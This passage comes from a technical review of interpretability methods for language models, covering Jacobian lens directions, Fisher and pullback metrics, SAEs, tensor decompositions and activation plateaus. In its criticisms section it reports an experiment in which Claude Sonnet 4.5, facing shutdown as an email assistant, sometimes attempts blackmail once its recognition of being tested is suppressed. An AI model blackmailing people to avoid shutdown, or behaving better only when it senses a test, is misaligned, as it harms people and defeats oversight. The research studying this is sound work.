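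At the start of the middle layers, the 1% of SAE features with the most concentrated readings had even higher ratios than the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses, and that some SAE features may come closer because they don't have to correspond to a single token.

### Criticisms of the lens

We have little reason to expect a model's concepts to match its vocabulary one for one. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears in the lens as two separate words. A model that splits numbers into digits could still represent twenty-two as a single quantity, but the lens would have no row for it. The lens is therefore an approximate way to find the directions in which a model stores intermediate results, and SAEs or probes may find some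 of the same directions.

Errors in the directions harm interventions more than readings. If a lens direction is slightly wrong, the right word will probably still appear near the top of the list. But removing that direction from an activation leaves part of the concept behind, and adding a large multiple of it adds the same multiple of the error.

Experiments are also harder to interpret when the model writes a long answer, because removing a word's direction makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it has already written affects what it does next. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers it will soon be shut down and has the means to blackmail the executive responsible. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of answers in which the model said it was in a test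 fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that the model's internal recognition of the test had helped to prevent blackmail. But the experiment can't separate the effect of reducing that recognition from the effect of the model writing about it less. The experiments on spiders and line lengths are easier to interpret because they need only a very short answer.

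Given these problems, a lens reading is more useful for suggesting a hypothesis than for confirming one. The word "fake" in a reading is a good reason to investigate whether the model has noticed a deception, but it doesn't establish that the model has.

### Averaging the squares

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) tested E[JᵀJ] directly in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. They studied PolarBERT, a transformer that processes signals from the IceCube neutrino detector. For each event, the transformer produces a summary activation of 256 numbers. A small output network, the direction head, uses this activation to predict which direction the neutrino came from. They computed the head's Jacobian for 8,000 simulated events, averaged JᵀJ and found the eigenvectors of the average.

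The leading eigenvector accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity on a separate set of events, and repeating the calculation on that set gave a leading eigenvector only 5.6° away. But for the median event, the original eigenvector accounted for 0% of the head's sensitivity, and the mean over events was 14.9%. For most events, the head hardly responded to small changes in any direction. A minority of events with large Jacobians dominated the average, as with the direction in the table that affects only one input in a hundred.

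The leading eigenvector also didn't match the features from an SAE. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had trained an SAE with 1,024 directions and kept only features that passed tests on new events and comparisons with similar events. One of these features responds to bright events with little noise. None of the features they kept had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.15 with the eigenvector, so all were at least 81° away from it. The eigenvector didn't match the leading principal components either, with similarities of 0.62 and 0.52, or any physical quantity for which the team had trained a probe.

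Interventions supported this result. Removing the bright-event feature changed the head's error by 0.03°, whereas replacing the whole activation with its average changed the predicted direction by about 56°. In this case, the stiff direction wasn't interpretable, and the head wasn't very sensitive to the features that were. Features and stiff directions agreed much better for a dictionary trained to preserve the head's output as well as the activation. Its features that affected the head had a similarity of about 0.8 with the head's most sensitive directions.

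The result changed when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues fed the same activations to an uncertainty head trained to predict the size of the direction head's error. Removing the bright-event feature raised the predicted error by roughly a third. This makes sense because an event's brightness affects how accurately it can be reconstructed. A feature can therefore be sloppy for one output and important for another.

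For the uncertainty head, the leading eigenvector accounted for 78% of the total sensitivity and a median of 77% at individual events. Averaging is supposed to find shared directions like this, but this one has a simple explanation. The head outputs a single number, and a linear predictor did about as well. A linear function has the same Jacobian at every input, so with one output its only stiff direction is its weight vector. The eigenvector was closer to a probe for the size of the error than to any single SAE feature, so it probably combines several features that help predict the error.

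### The Local Interaction Basis

In 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and several collaborators developed a method that combines sensitivity with the variance of the activations. They called it the Local Interaction Basis. It changes the coordinates of each layer in two steps:

1. Apply principal component analysis to the activations, and discard directions in which they don't vary.
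2. Collect gradient vectors of the next layer over many inputs, stack them in a matrix and align the coordinates with its right singular vectors. Discard directions that don't affect later computation.

Stacking the gradients is equivalent to averaging squared sensitivity over the inputs. If D is the stacked matrix, DᵀD is the sum of JᵀJ over the inputs, so the right singular vectors of D are the eigenvectors of E[JᵀJ]. Together, the two steps resemble balanced truncation, with principal component analysis in place of controllability and the gradients in place of observability.

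The researchers hoped that the new coordinates would make the connections between layers sparse, so that each feature would affect only a few features in the next layer. They measured these connections with integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference activation to the actual one. Then they drew the connections as a graph and looked for modules, which are groups of features that interact mainly with one another.

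This worked in two small networks, one that adds numbers with wraparound, like hours on a clock, and one that classifies images. The connections were sparser than before, and the researchers could identify circuits. In the addition network, the modules corresponded to separate wave frequencies, which such networks are known to use. However, Apollo Research describes the published graph as cherry-picked.

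The method failed in language models. Connections were only slightly sparser than with principal component analysis alone in TinyStories-1M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and no sparser in GPT-2 Small. The researchers found no modules or interpretable features in either model.

One possible explanation is that gradients miss important connections when a softmax is saturated, because small changes then have almost no effect. According to a reply in the discussion under Apollo Research's summary, gradients along a whole path from a baseline gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely. Another, which Apollo Research favours, is superposition. The method deliberately left superposition out and looked for no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it could not represent a larger set of overlapping features.

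### Keeping track of which input responded

Both averages discard the information about which inputs produced a response. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, keeps that information. The "NTK" is the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how the network's weights affect its outputs on them:

K(x₁, x₂) = Σ_μ (∂f(x₁)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x₂)/∂W_μ)

Here f is an output of the network and the sum runs over its weights W_μ. The kernel is large if the same changes to the weights would move both outputs strongly in the same direction. If J holds the derivatives, with one row per input and one column per weight, then K = JJᵀ. The matrix JᵀJ, familiar from sloppy models, has the same nonzero eigenvalues, but its eigenvectors are combinations of weights. An eigenvector of K has one score per input, which shows how much that input's output would respond to a stiff change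 in the weights. Because these eigenvectors are not directions in activation space, Lin tested whether the scores matched known properties of the inputs.

Lin's first test used a small network that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29, and whose solution is known. The first layer represents a and b as waves of various frequencies, and the second layer combines these into waves in a + b and a − b. Each of the four families of waves (in a, b, a + b and a − b) spans 28 dimensions. The kernel's spectrum had two blocks of 56 eigenvalues with a sharp drop after each, so each block matches the combined dimensions of two families.

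A block that contains a whole family scores 28. The first block scored 27.5 for the waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8. Results were similar for a one-layer transformer that learned to add using only two frequencies.

This excellent match applies to whole blocks, not to the individual eigenvectors within them. The first block already matched the waves in a and b before training, because of how the inputs and network are set up. The second block's match with the waves in a + b developed during training and grew fastest at about the time the network began to solve examples it hadn't seen, so the second block's match is much better evidence of something the network learned.

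For a language model, Lin used Gemma-3-270M and 1,024 short passages from children's stories. At each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors and checked whether any of them identified the grammatical type of the word that the model predicted next. The comparison was with the top 25 principal components of the activations at each layer. In both cases, Lin chose the best candidate on half of the passages and scored it on the other half. The score is the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance:

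| Property of the predicted word | Tangent kernel | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better than the principal components on all eight parts of speech and on five of the six other grammatical properties. This is not very surprising, because the properties describe the model's output and the kernel uses derivatives of that output, while the principal components use only the activations. Lin acknowledges that the results are correlational, and the study included no interventions. It also did not compare the kernel with an SAE, because Lin judged the 65,000 tokens in the passages too few to train one.

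### Factorising instead of averaging

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, also work with derivatives with respect to the weights. They compute a separate Fisher matrix F_i for each example and approximate them all using a shared set of vectors h_j:

F_i ≈ Σ_j W_ij h_j h_jᵀ, with W_ij ≥ 0

The coefficient W_ij is the amount of component j in example i. This decomposition can recover directions that an average loses. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the outputs on half the examples are sensitive only along a unit vector g, and on the other half only along a unit vector h, 60° away. The average of ggᵀ and hhᵀ has eigenvectors along g + h and g − h, with eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25. Neither eigenvector is g or h, although both directions can be read exactly from the separate matrices.

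Matena and Raffel also scale each example's matrix to the same size, so that a few unusual examples with large matrices don't dominate the result. A similar adjustment might have made the average in the neutrino study more representative.

In a test of the method on a language model with 360 million parameters, human raters saw a common theme, such as questions about how to lose weight quickly, in the top examples of 78% of components on a task about question topics and 90% on a trivia task. They saw one in only 3% and 1% of random groups.

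The best evidence that factorising helps comes from a simpler version of the method, which uses one gradient per example instead of the full Fisher matrix. Matena and Raffel compared it with a singular value decomposition of the same gradients, which gives the eigenvectors of their mean square. They then perturbed the model's weights along each component and measured how much more the predictions changed on that component's top examples than on random ones. On four tasks, the ratio was 15 to 51 for the factorisation and 2 to 6 for the singular vectors. Since both methods started from the same gradients, much of the difference probably comes from the decomposition.

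On the four tasks, the model gave the same prediction for all of the top 16 examples in 23–69% of the full method's components, but in 2–10% of SAE features. The comparison with SAEs is harder to judge because this measure favours methods that use derivatives of the output, and SAEs don't use them.

### A test of Fisher geometry against coactivation

A test at the interpretability company Goodfire shows that sensitivity can miss known mechanisms. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner started with networks whose weight matrices other methods had already split into simple pieces. Mayner then compared two ways of grouping the pieces that belong to the same mechanism. Fisher geometry groups pieces that have similar effects on the output, while coactivation groups pieces that matter on the same inputs.

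On 20 small networks with known mechanisms, coactivation scored 0.992 and Fisher geometry scored −0.012, where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance. K-FAC, a related method that also takes the weights into account, scored 0.248. Mayner had predicted that Fisher geometry would score highest, and it clearly failed, though the test concerned pieces of weight matrices and not directions in activation space.

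Part of the reason may be that two mechanisms can have the same effect on the output but respond to different inputs. In artificial cases of this kind, coactivation beat Fisher geometry by 0.48 when the mechanisms became active independently. The pullback metric G likewise can't distinguish activation directions that have the same effect on the output but are active on different inputs.

On another set of 27 artificial problems, Fisher geometry scored 0.36 and coactivation scored about zero. But coactivation carried no useful signal in those problems, so the results don't show that Fisher geometry can do better when both methods work. In a language model with 67 million parameters, where the true mechanisms are unknown, Mayner measured how much the predictions changed when only some of the groups remained active. The predictions changed more with groups from Fisher geometry than with groups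 from coactivation or from a control that ignored the direction of each piece's effect.

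## Can eigenvectors recover features that overlap?

Even after averaging over inputs, a full set of eigenvectors of G can't match every feature in superposition. Because G is symmetric, any two eigenvectors u and v with eigenvalues λ and μ satisfy λ(u·v) = μ(u·v). So u and v are at right angles unless their eigenvalues are equal, in which case we choose them to be at right angles. This gives d eigenvectors in d dimensions. Features in superposition overlap, and there may be more than d of them.

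### Two features, then three

Suppose the later layers read each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with a unit vector f_i, and that small changes in these readings affect the output equally and independently. Then

G = Σ_i f_i f_iᵀ

and the effect of a small step δ is δᵀGδ = Σ_i (f_i·δ)², which is twice the KL divergence.

Take two features 60° apart, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.5, 0.866). Adding up the two matrices gives

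G = [ 1.25  0.433 ; 0.433  0.75 ]

Neither eigenvector is a feature, as with g and h in the averaging example. One points along f₁ + f₂, 30° from both features, and has eigenvalue 1.5. The other points along f₁ − f₂ and has eigenvalue 0.5. A unit step along f₁ + f₂ has an effect of 1.5, compared with 1.25 for a unit step along either feature, so the stiffest direction is a mixture of the two features.

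With three features 120° apart in a plane, the sum is G = 1.5 I, where I is the identity matrix, so every direction is an equally stiff eigenvector. Two features at right angles with 1.5 times the weight give the same G, as do five features in a regular pentagon with 0.6 times the weight, so G doesn't determine even the number of features.

Real features may overlap much less than this. *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 test suite for sparse autoencoders, uses random directions as the starting point for its synthetic features and notes that the typical overlap between such directions shrinks as 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, 1/√d is about 0.016, or an angle of about 89°.

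If two features have equal weight, the eigenvectors are their sum and difference, however small the overlap. For features this close to orthogonal, each eigenvector is about 45° from both features. The eigenvectors come close to the features only if the weights differ enough. When one of these two features has 10% more weight than the other, the leading eigenvector is about 9° from it. In the 60° example, giving f₁ four times the weight of f₂ brings the leading eigenvector within 7° of f₁. The other eigenvector must be at right angles to the first, so it is 37° from f₂.

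Eigenvectors should therefore work best when there are only a few features, nearly orthogonal and clearly different in strength. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, for example, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three independent hidden variables, which differed in how long they kept their values. In every training run, the singular vectors of the mean Jacobian corresponded to the three variables, in the order the theory predicted.

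*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Apollo Research's method, reports a similar success in an image classifier. At each layer, a single direction accounted for most of the separation between animals and vehicles. In the final layer, that direction alone scored 0.932 on the task, compared with 0.946 for the whole network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Principal component analysis spread the same distinction over several directions.

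In a language model, the number of features is likely to be a bigger problem. If 65,536 random features of equal weight shared 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalues of G would all lie between about 9 and 25, and the eigenvectors would reveal almost nothing about individual features. GPT-2 Small's eigenvalues fall far more steeply, so equal weights can't fully explain them. The eigenvectors may pick out a few features with large weights at a given input, but they would still mix the many features with similar weights.

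The same limit applies to methods that decompose the activations themselves. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix can't reveal more features than the layer has neurons. Shi and colleagues note that factor analysis and independent component analysis, in their usual forms, have the same limit, which is a reason to use wider dictionaries such as those of SAEs. They add that a wider dictionary supplies more candidates but doesn't establish that any of them are features.

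### Many sets of features give the same matrix

If we put the features in the columns of a matrix F, then G = FFᵀ. Replacing F with FQ, where Q is any rotation, gives FQQᵀFᵀ, which is G again. So the original features and infinitely many mixtures of them all give the same G.

A matrix of rank two or more never has a unique decomposition into matrices of rank one, as *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) notes. *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (2013) calls this the rotation problem and traces it to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work in 1904. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013) explains that the singular value decomposition is unique only because it requires the directions to be orthogonal. The right angles between stiff directions therefore come from the method and are not evidence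 that the model represents concepts in orthogonal directions.

The Jacobian lens gets around the rotation problem by using extra information. Ostrow and colleagues show that the lens direction for a token is a weighted sum of the mean Jacobian's input singular vectors v_i:

Σ_i σ_i (u_i·w) v_i

Here σ_i is the singular value, u_i is the matching output vector and w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The vocabulary therefore determines which mixtures of singular vectors to use.

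### Stiffness depends on how we measure distance

Replacing h with Ah turns G into A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, which changes its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the model's output determines the hidden state only up to an invertible linear transformation, so we can't use the output to decide which coordinates are right.

In the 60° example, the stiffest direction was 30° from f₁. Suppose A doubles the coordinate along f₁. If we find the stiffest direction in the new coordinates and translate it back into the old ones, it is 78° from f₁, on the far side of f₂. The 60° angle between the features also depends on the coordinates, because the overlap between features depends on how we measure angles, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues.

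Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016), in *The geometry of sloppiness*, build this dependence into their definition of sloppiness. A model is sloppy if distances measured by changes in its predictions differ greatly from distances measured by a reference metric. The usual ratio of eigenvalues uses Euclidean distance as the reference metric. They consider this reasonable for the rate constants of chemical reactions, but it's harder to defend for the residual stream.

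*Causal Geometry* (2020) proposes measuring distance in parameter space by how precisely an experimenter can set each parameter. That helps in a laboratory, but we can set a network's activations as precisely as we like in any direction, so precision gives us no basis for scaling directions differently.

The natural ruler for activations is their covariance matrix C, which measures each step in standard deviations. Instead of Gv = λv, we solve

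Gv = λC⁻¹v

A change of coordinates transforms both sides in the same way, so the eigenvalues and their corresponding directions stay the same. The ranking can differ a lot from the one under ordinary distance. Suppose one direction has eigenvalue 1 but activations vary along it with a standard deviation of only 0.1, while another has eigenvalue 0.01 and a standard deviation of 10. If the two directions are uncorrelated in C, their new eigenvalues are 0.01 and 1, so the sloppy direction becomes the stiff one.

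Bushnaq and colleagues used this ruler when they rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction before computing singular vectors. Like the equal-variance coordinates that Zhang recommends, this rescaling requires a sample of activations. To invert C, the sample must contain more activations than there are dimensions.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product, which lets us measure distances using only the weights. It is based on the covariance of the unembedding rows over the whole vocabulary, and is meant to make concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. However, it is defined on the final hidden state. If we carry it back to an earlier layer with the same Jacobian that we used for G, and that Jacobian is invertible, the Jacobian cancels. The eigenvalues are then identical at every layer, so they can't show what the layers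 in between amplify or suppress.

Changing the inner product doesn't allow more orthogonal features than there are dimensions either. A better choice can make two features that are 60° apart orthogonal, but no choice can make three features in a plane all orthogonal to each other.

### Comparing several inputs

The rotation problem applies to a single matrix, and a second input can sometimes solve it. Suppose the two features 60° apart have weights 2 and 1 at one input, and weights 1 and 2 at another:

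G₁ = 2f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ = [ 2.25  0.433 ; 0.433  0.75 ]

G₂ = f₁f₁ᵀ + 2f₂f₂ᵀ = [ 1.5  0.866 ; 0.866  1.5 ]

Neither feature is an eigenvector of either matrix. But the second feature cancels in 2G₁ − G₂, leaving 3f₁f₁ᵀ, a rank-one matrix whose only direction is f₁. We can find this combination without knowing the features by finding the values of t where the determinant of G₁ − tG₂ is zero. The two solutions, t = ½ and t = 2, give f₁ and f₂ respectively. The answer doesn't depend on how we measure distance, because a change of coordinates affects both matrices in the same way.

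This works only if the features keep their directions from input to input while their relative weights change. It also fails for three features in a plane. Any symmetric 2 × 2 matrix is a combination of f₁f₁ᵀ, f₂f₂ᵀ and f₃f₃ᵀ, so every direction in the plane gives a rank-one combination, and the features can't be distinguished from other directions. Higher dimensions leave room for more features, since a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096.

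Sparsity helps even in the plane, because at any input where only one of the three features matters, G has rank one and its stiff eigenvector is that feature's direction.

Mathematicians have used this approach to recover the weights of small networks. In a network with one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the input is a weighted sum of rank-one matrices aaᵀ, one for each neuron's weight vector a. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to collect these second-derivative matrices at many inputs, estimate the space they span and search that space for matrices of rank one. In experiments in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (2018), about 20 second-derivative matrices, the theoretical minimum, were usually enough to recover all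 20 weight vectors. Those vectors were nearly orthogonal, which makes the problem easier. *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (2022) uses the same search for wider networks.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) relies on sparsity instead, and works with directions in weight space. The method looks for a set of directions, shared across inputs, so that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any one input. In small networks built from known parts, it recovered the parts almost perfectly. It has also been applied to a real transformer, but nobody knows the correct parts there in advance.

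### Tensors can have unique decompositions

Higher derivatives contain information that G lacks. The second derivatives of several outputs form a tensor, an array with three indices instead of a matrix's two. If each feature affects the outputs through its own curved response, the tensor is

T_ijk = Σ_r u_ri f_rj f_rk

where i selects an output, j and k select coordinates of the activation, and u_r describes how feature r bends each output. A sum like this often has only one possible set of terms, even if the features aren't orthogonal.

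A theorem by Kruskal from 1977 gives a sufficient condition, which *Masked prediction tasks* (2022) states as

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

R is the number of terms, and A, B and C are matrices whose columns are the vectors for each index. The Kruskal rank k of a matrix is the largest number such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. For two features 60° apart with different output vectors, all three matrices have k = 2, so the condition is 6 ≥ 6 and the tensor identifies both features. For three features in a plane, the left side is at most 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and the right side is 8, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the tensor identifies them.

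With 4,096 outputs and 4,096 activation dimensions, Kruskal's condition guarantees a unique decomposition for up to 6,143 features in general position, but it doesn't provide a way to compute them. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that works for almost any choice of up to nearly 2d components, or about 8,000 for d = 4,096. If the components are random, earlier algorithms can recover roughly d^1.5 of them, or about 260,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, even computing the number of terms is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every tensor is very unlikely.

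These results are encouraging, but a language model is a harder case. Its tensor has about 69 billion entries for each input, although some algorithms avoid writing it out. The layers also compute things that don't fit a sum of separate features, and these act as noise. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* proves a version of Kruskal's theorem that tolerates small errors, but Kothari and colleagues leave the robustness of their own algorithm to future work.

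The second derivatives can also be uninformative. In a network built only from linear maps and ReLUs, they are zero almost everywhere. Deep causal transcoding, a method for finding steering vectors, uses the link to tensor decompositions but also uses the network's response to larger steps.

### Responses that grow faster than the square

If a network damps the small false readings that superposition causes, it should respond more to one large reading than to the same step spread over several features. A simple model of such a response is

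R(δ) = Σ_i |f_i·δ|^p

At p = 2 this is the quadratic effect that G describes. The table gives R for a step of length one:

| p | Two orthogonal features: along one | Two orthogonal features: halfway between | Three features 120° apart: along one | Three features 120° apart: at right angles to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
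| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.84 |

For two orthogonal features of equal weight and p = 2, the steps that produce a given response form a circle, so the response can't be used to tell the features from their mixtures. At p = 4, a step along the diagonal between the features produces half the response of an equally long step along either feature, and it has to be 19% longer to have the same effect.

The three overlapping features are harder to pick out. They produce the smallest response at p = 3, the same response as every other direction at p = 4, and the largest only at p = 6. So p above 2 doesn't guarantee that features stand out when they overlap this much, which matters because the values of p measured in language models are only a little above 2.

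Features in a large space overlap much less, and there the choice of p matters a great deal. In the earlier example of 65,536 random features in 4,096 dimensions, at p = 2 a step along a feature has an effect of about 17 and a step in a random direction has an effect of about 16, because thousands of tiny readings add up. At p = 4 the effects are about 1.01 and 0.012, so a step along a feature has more than 80 times the effect of a step in a random direction.

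A larger p also changes what a search for stiff directions can find. Among steps of equal length, the quadratic effect peaks only at the leading eigenvector and its opposite, unless the largest eigenvalue is repeated, so every uphill search ends there. With higher powers, each feature can have its own peak, and the peaks don't have to be at right angles, so repeated searches could find more than d features. Kothari and colleagues describe algorithms for random tensors that depend on a similar fact, that the largest values occur close to the hidden components.

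None of this is visible in G, which describes only the quadratic term of the KL divergence, ½δᵀGδ. For any smooth response, the cubic and higher terms shrink faster than the quadratic term as the step δ gets shorter.

For example, suppose each of two orthogonal features contributes 0.01s² + s⁴ to the response, where s is the feature's reading. For a step of length 0.01, the response along the diagonal between them is 0.5% smaller than along either feature. For a step of length 1, it is about half as large. G contains only the 0.01s² part, so it is the same at either step size. If the quadratic part were missing, G would be zero and no direction would be stiff, but larger steps would still reveal the features.

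Any p above 2 therefore has to be measured with finite perturbations. Dufresne and colleagues define a suitable measure for sloppy models, called multiscale sloppiness. It compares the largest and smallest effects among all steps of a given length and approaches the ordinary ratio of eigenvalues as the length goes to zero.

### What the stiff subspace can still tell us

The stiff eigenvectors can together narrow the search for features even if none of them is a feature. Suppose only k features affect the output at some input, with k smaller than d. A step at right angles to all of them has no effect to second order, so G has rank at most k, and its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the same space as the features. Two features 60° apart in a space of 4,096 dimensions would give two such eigenvectors. Neither would be a feature, but we would only have to search the plane they span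 to find the features.

*Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* uses this by first finding the active subspace and then looking for individual weight vectors inside it. In a language model, we could check how much of an SAE direction lies in the stiff subspace. On average, a random direction in GPT-2 Small would have only 2.3% of its squared length in an 18-dimensional subspace, so a much larger share would suggest that the output responds to the SAE direction. It wouldn't show that the direction is a feature, since any mixture of features inside the subspace would also have a large share.

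A direction with exactly zero effect has zero effect however we measure length in activation space. But the measured eigenvalues have no gap, so which directions count as stiff depends on how we measure length as well as on the cutoff.

Fisher measures can also rank what another method has found, as in Picozzi's trials with SAE features. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies a Fisher measure to the connections between tokens, learned features and outputs in a one-layer transformer. Removing the 70% of connections with the smallest estimated effect on the model's predictions raised its loss by only 0.01. The researchers nevertheless expect more progress from finding better features than from improving the measure that ranks them.

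## Do larger perturbations find what local eigenvectors miss?

A derivative describes the effect of a vanishingly small step. In trained language models, researchers often find that later layers hardly respond to a step in activation space until it reaches a certain size, and then respond strongly. They call the range with little response an activation plateau.

### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), the experiments start with ten-token passages of web text. Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 Small on each passage, changed the activation at the last position after the first layer, and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. In one version they rotated the activation, which keeps its length constant and so separates the effect of its direction from the effect of its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim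 (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write such a rotation as

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥/‖d⊥‖

Here a is the original activation, α is the angle, and d⊥ is the part of the chosen direction d at right angles to a. A rotation by α moves the activation a distance of 2‖a‖ sin(α/2), so a rotation of 40° moves it by 68% of its length.

When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations in random directions, the predictions barely changed until about 40°. They then started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the predictions began to change immediately. The flat response therefore depends on starting from a real activation.

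They also found that rotating towards the activation from another passage ended the plateau sooner than rotating towards a random vector. Heimersheim later became less confident in this second result because problems with the random baseline may explain much of the difference. The first result may also just reflect GPT-2 behaving strangely on activations it never normally produces.

### Stable regions

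In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved between two real activations instead. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, replaced A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. The models they tested had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

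For two prompts about a house at the end of a street, one ending in "was very" and the other in "was in", the final hidden state hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues suggest that activation space contains stable regions, and that prompts with similar meanings share a region. The evidence about meaning is limited to three similar pairs and three dissimilar ones, and the contrast between them was weaker in larger models.

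The evidence about training is stronger. Using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, Janiak and colleagues found that the curves were nearly straight in models with random weights and became more step-like as training progressed, so the architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. The curves were also sharper in larger models. The spectrum of the pullback Fisher metric G still lacks a control with random weights.

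Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may not hold for the whole Gemma family.

### The effect of depth

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, investigated where the plateaus come from in GPT-2 Large, using the same kind of path between two prompts. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. They also measured stretches of the same number of layers at different depths in the network. Plateaus still appeared in the late stretches, though early layers had a somewhat stronger effect.

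To find out which part of a layer caused the plateaus, they fixed the output of either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks at its average over the path. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus completely.

They then computed the Jacobian of each feed-forward block at every point on the path. Its overall size was low on the plateaus and rose to a peak at the boundary. These differences roughly multiply from layer to layer. For example, if each of 30 layers shrinks a step by 10% on the plateau and stretches it by 10% at the boundary, a step at the boundary ends up about 400 times larger than a step on the plateau that started at the same size. The study shows this mechanism in detail for a few examples in one model, so we don't know how much the details vary.

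### What a derivative on a plateau can miss

Suppose that a step of size s along direction A changes the later activations by 0.1s. Along direction B, the change is 5/(1 + exp(−4(s − 3))), which acts like a smooth switch that turns on at about s = 3:

| Step size | Response along A | Response along B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.9 |

At s = 0 the slope is 0.1 along A and 0.00012 along B, so the eigenvalue of JᵀJ for A is over 600,000 times that for B. By this measure B is extremely sloppy, but a step of size 4 along B has 12 times the effect of a step of the same size along A.

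The Jacobian at the boundary would reveal B, because the response is steepest there. But we can't compute that Jacobian without first taking a large step along B or a direction close to it.

Derivatives on a plateau can still be useful. Suppose two switches have the same shape, but one turns on at s = 2 and the other at s = 3. Both slopes at zero are tiny, but the slope for the nearer switch is about 55 times larger, so the Jacobian still ranks the two directions correctly. How much large steps add depends on how many directions in a real network are like B, which ranks far below less important ones.

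### Error correction and its rivals

The leading explanation for plateaus is that layers remove the interference caused by superposition. Suppose 100 features are active with strength 1, in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. An inactive feature then typically has a false reading of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. If every layer added an independent error of this size, the total after 16 layers would be about 0.6, which could easily affect later layers as an active feature would. A layer can prevent this by setting every small reading to zero before the errors build up.

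*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) includes an error-correction circuit like this in its theoretical networks, which compute whether pairs of features are both active. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) notes that an earlier construction worked for only one layer because errors accumulated, and presents a method that removes the errors so that a network can have any depth. Both papers are about what networks can do in principle, and neither establishes that trained language models correct errors this way.

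If language models ignore small feature readings, that would explain the plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel assume that a real activation in GPT-2 Small contains about 100 active features out of about 20,000. If each has strength 1 and they are nearly orthogonal, the activation's length is about 10, and a 40° rotation moves it by 6.8. If that movement is in a random direction, it changes a typical feature's reading by about 6.8/√768, or 0.25. A mechanism that ignores readings below 0.5 would remove most of these changes. A step of the same length along one feature would change that feature's reading by 6.8. In a random starting vector, many readings would already be close to the cutoff, so even a small step would push some across it.

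One of Heimersheim and Mendel's own checks fits this account poorly. The account assumes that a random step is spread thinly over thousands of features, but when they put random directions into a sparse autoencoder, the number of active features ranged from 10 to 20,000 and was most often about 30. However, a sparse autoencoder's encoder may not be the right tool for testing this.

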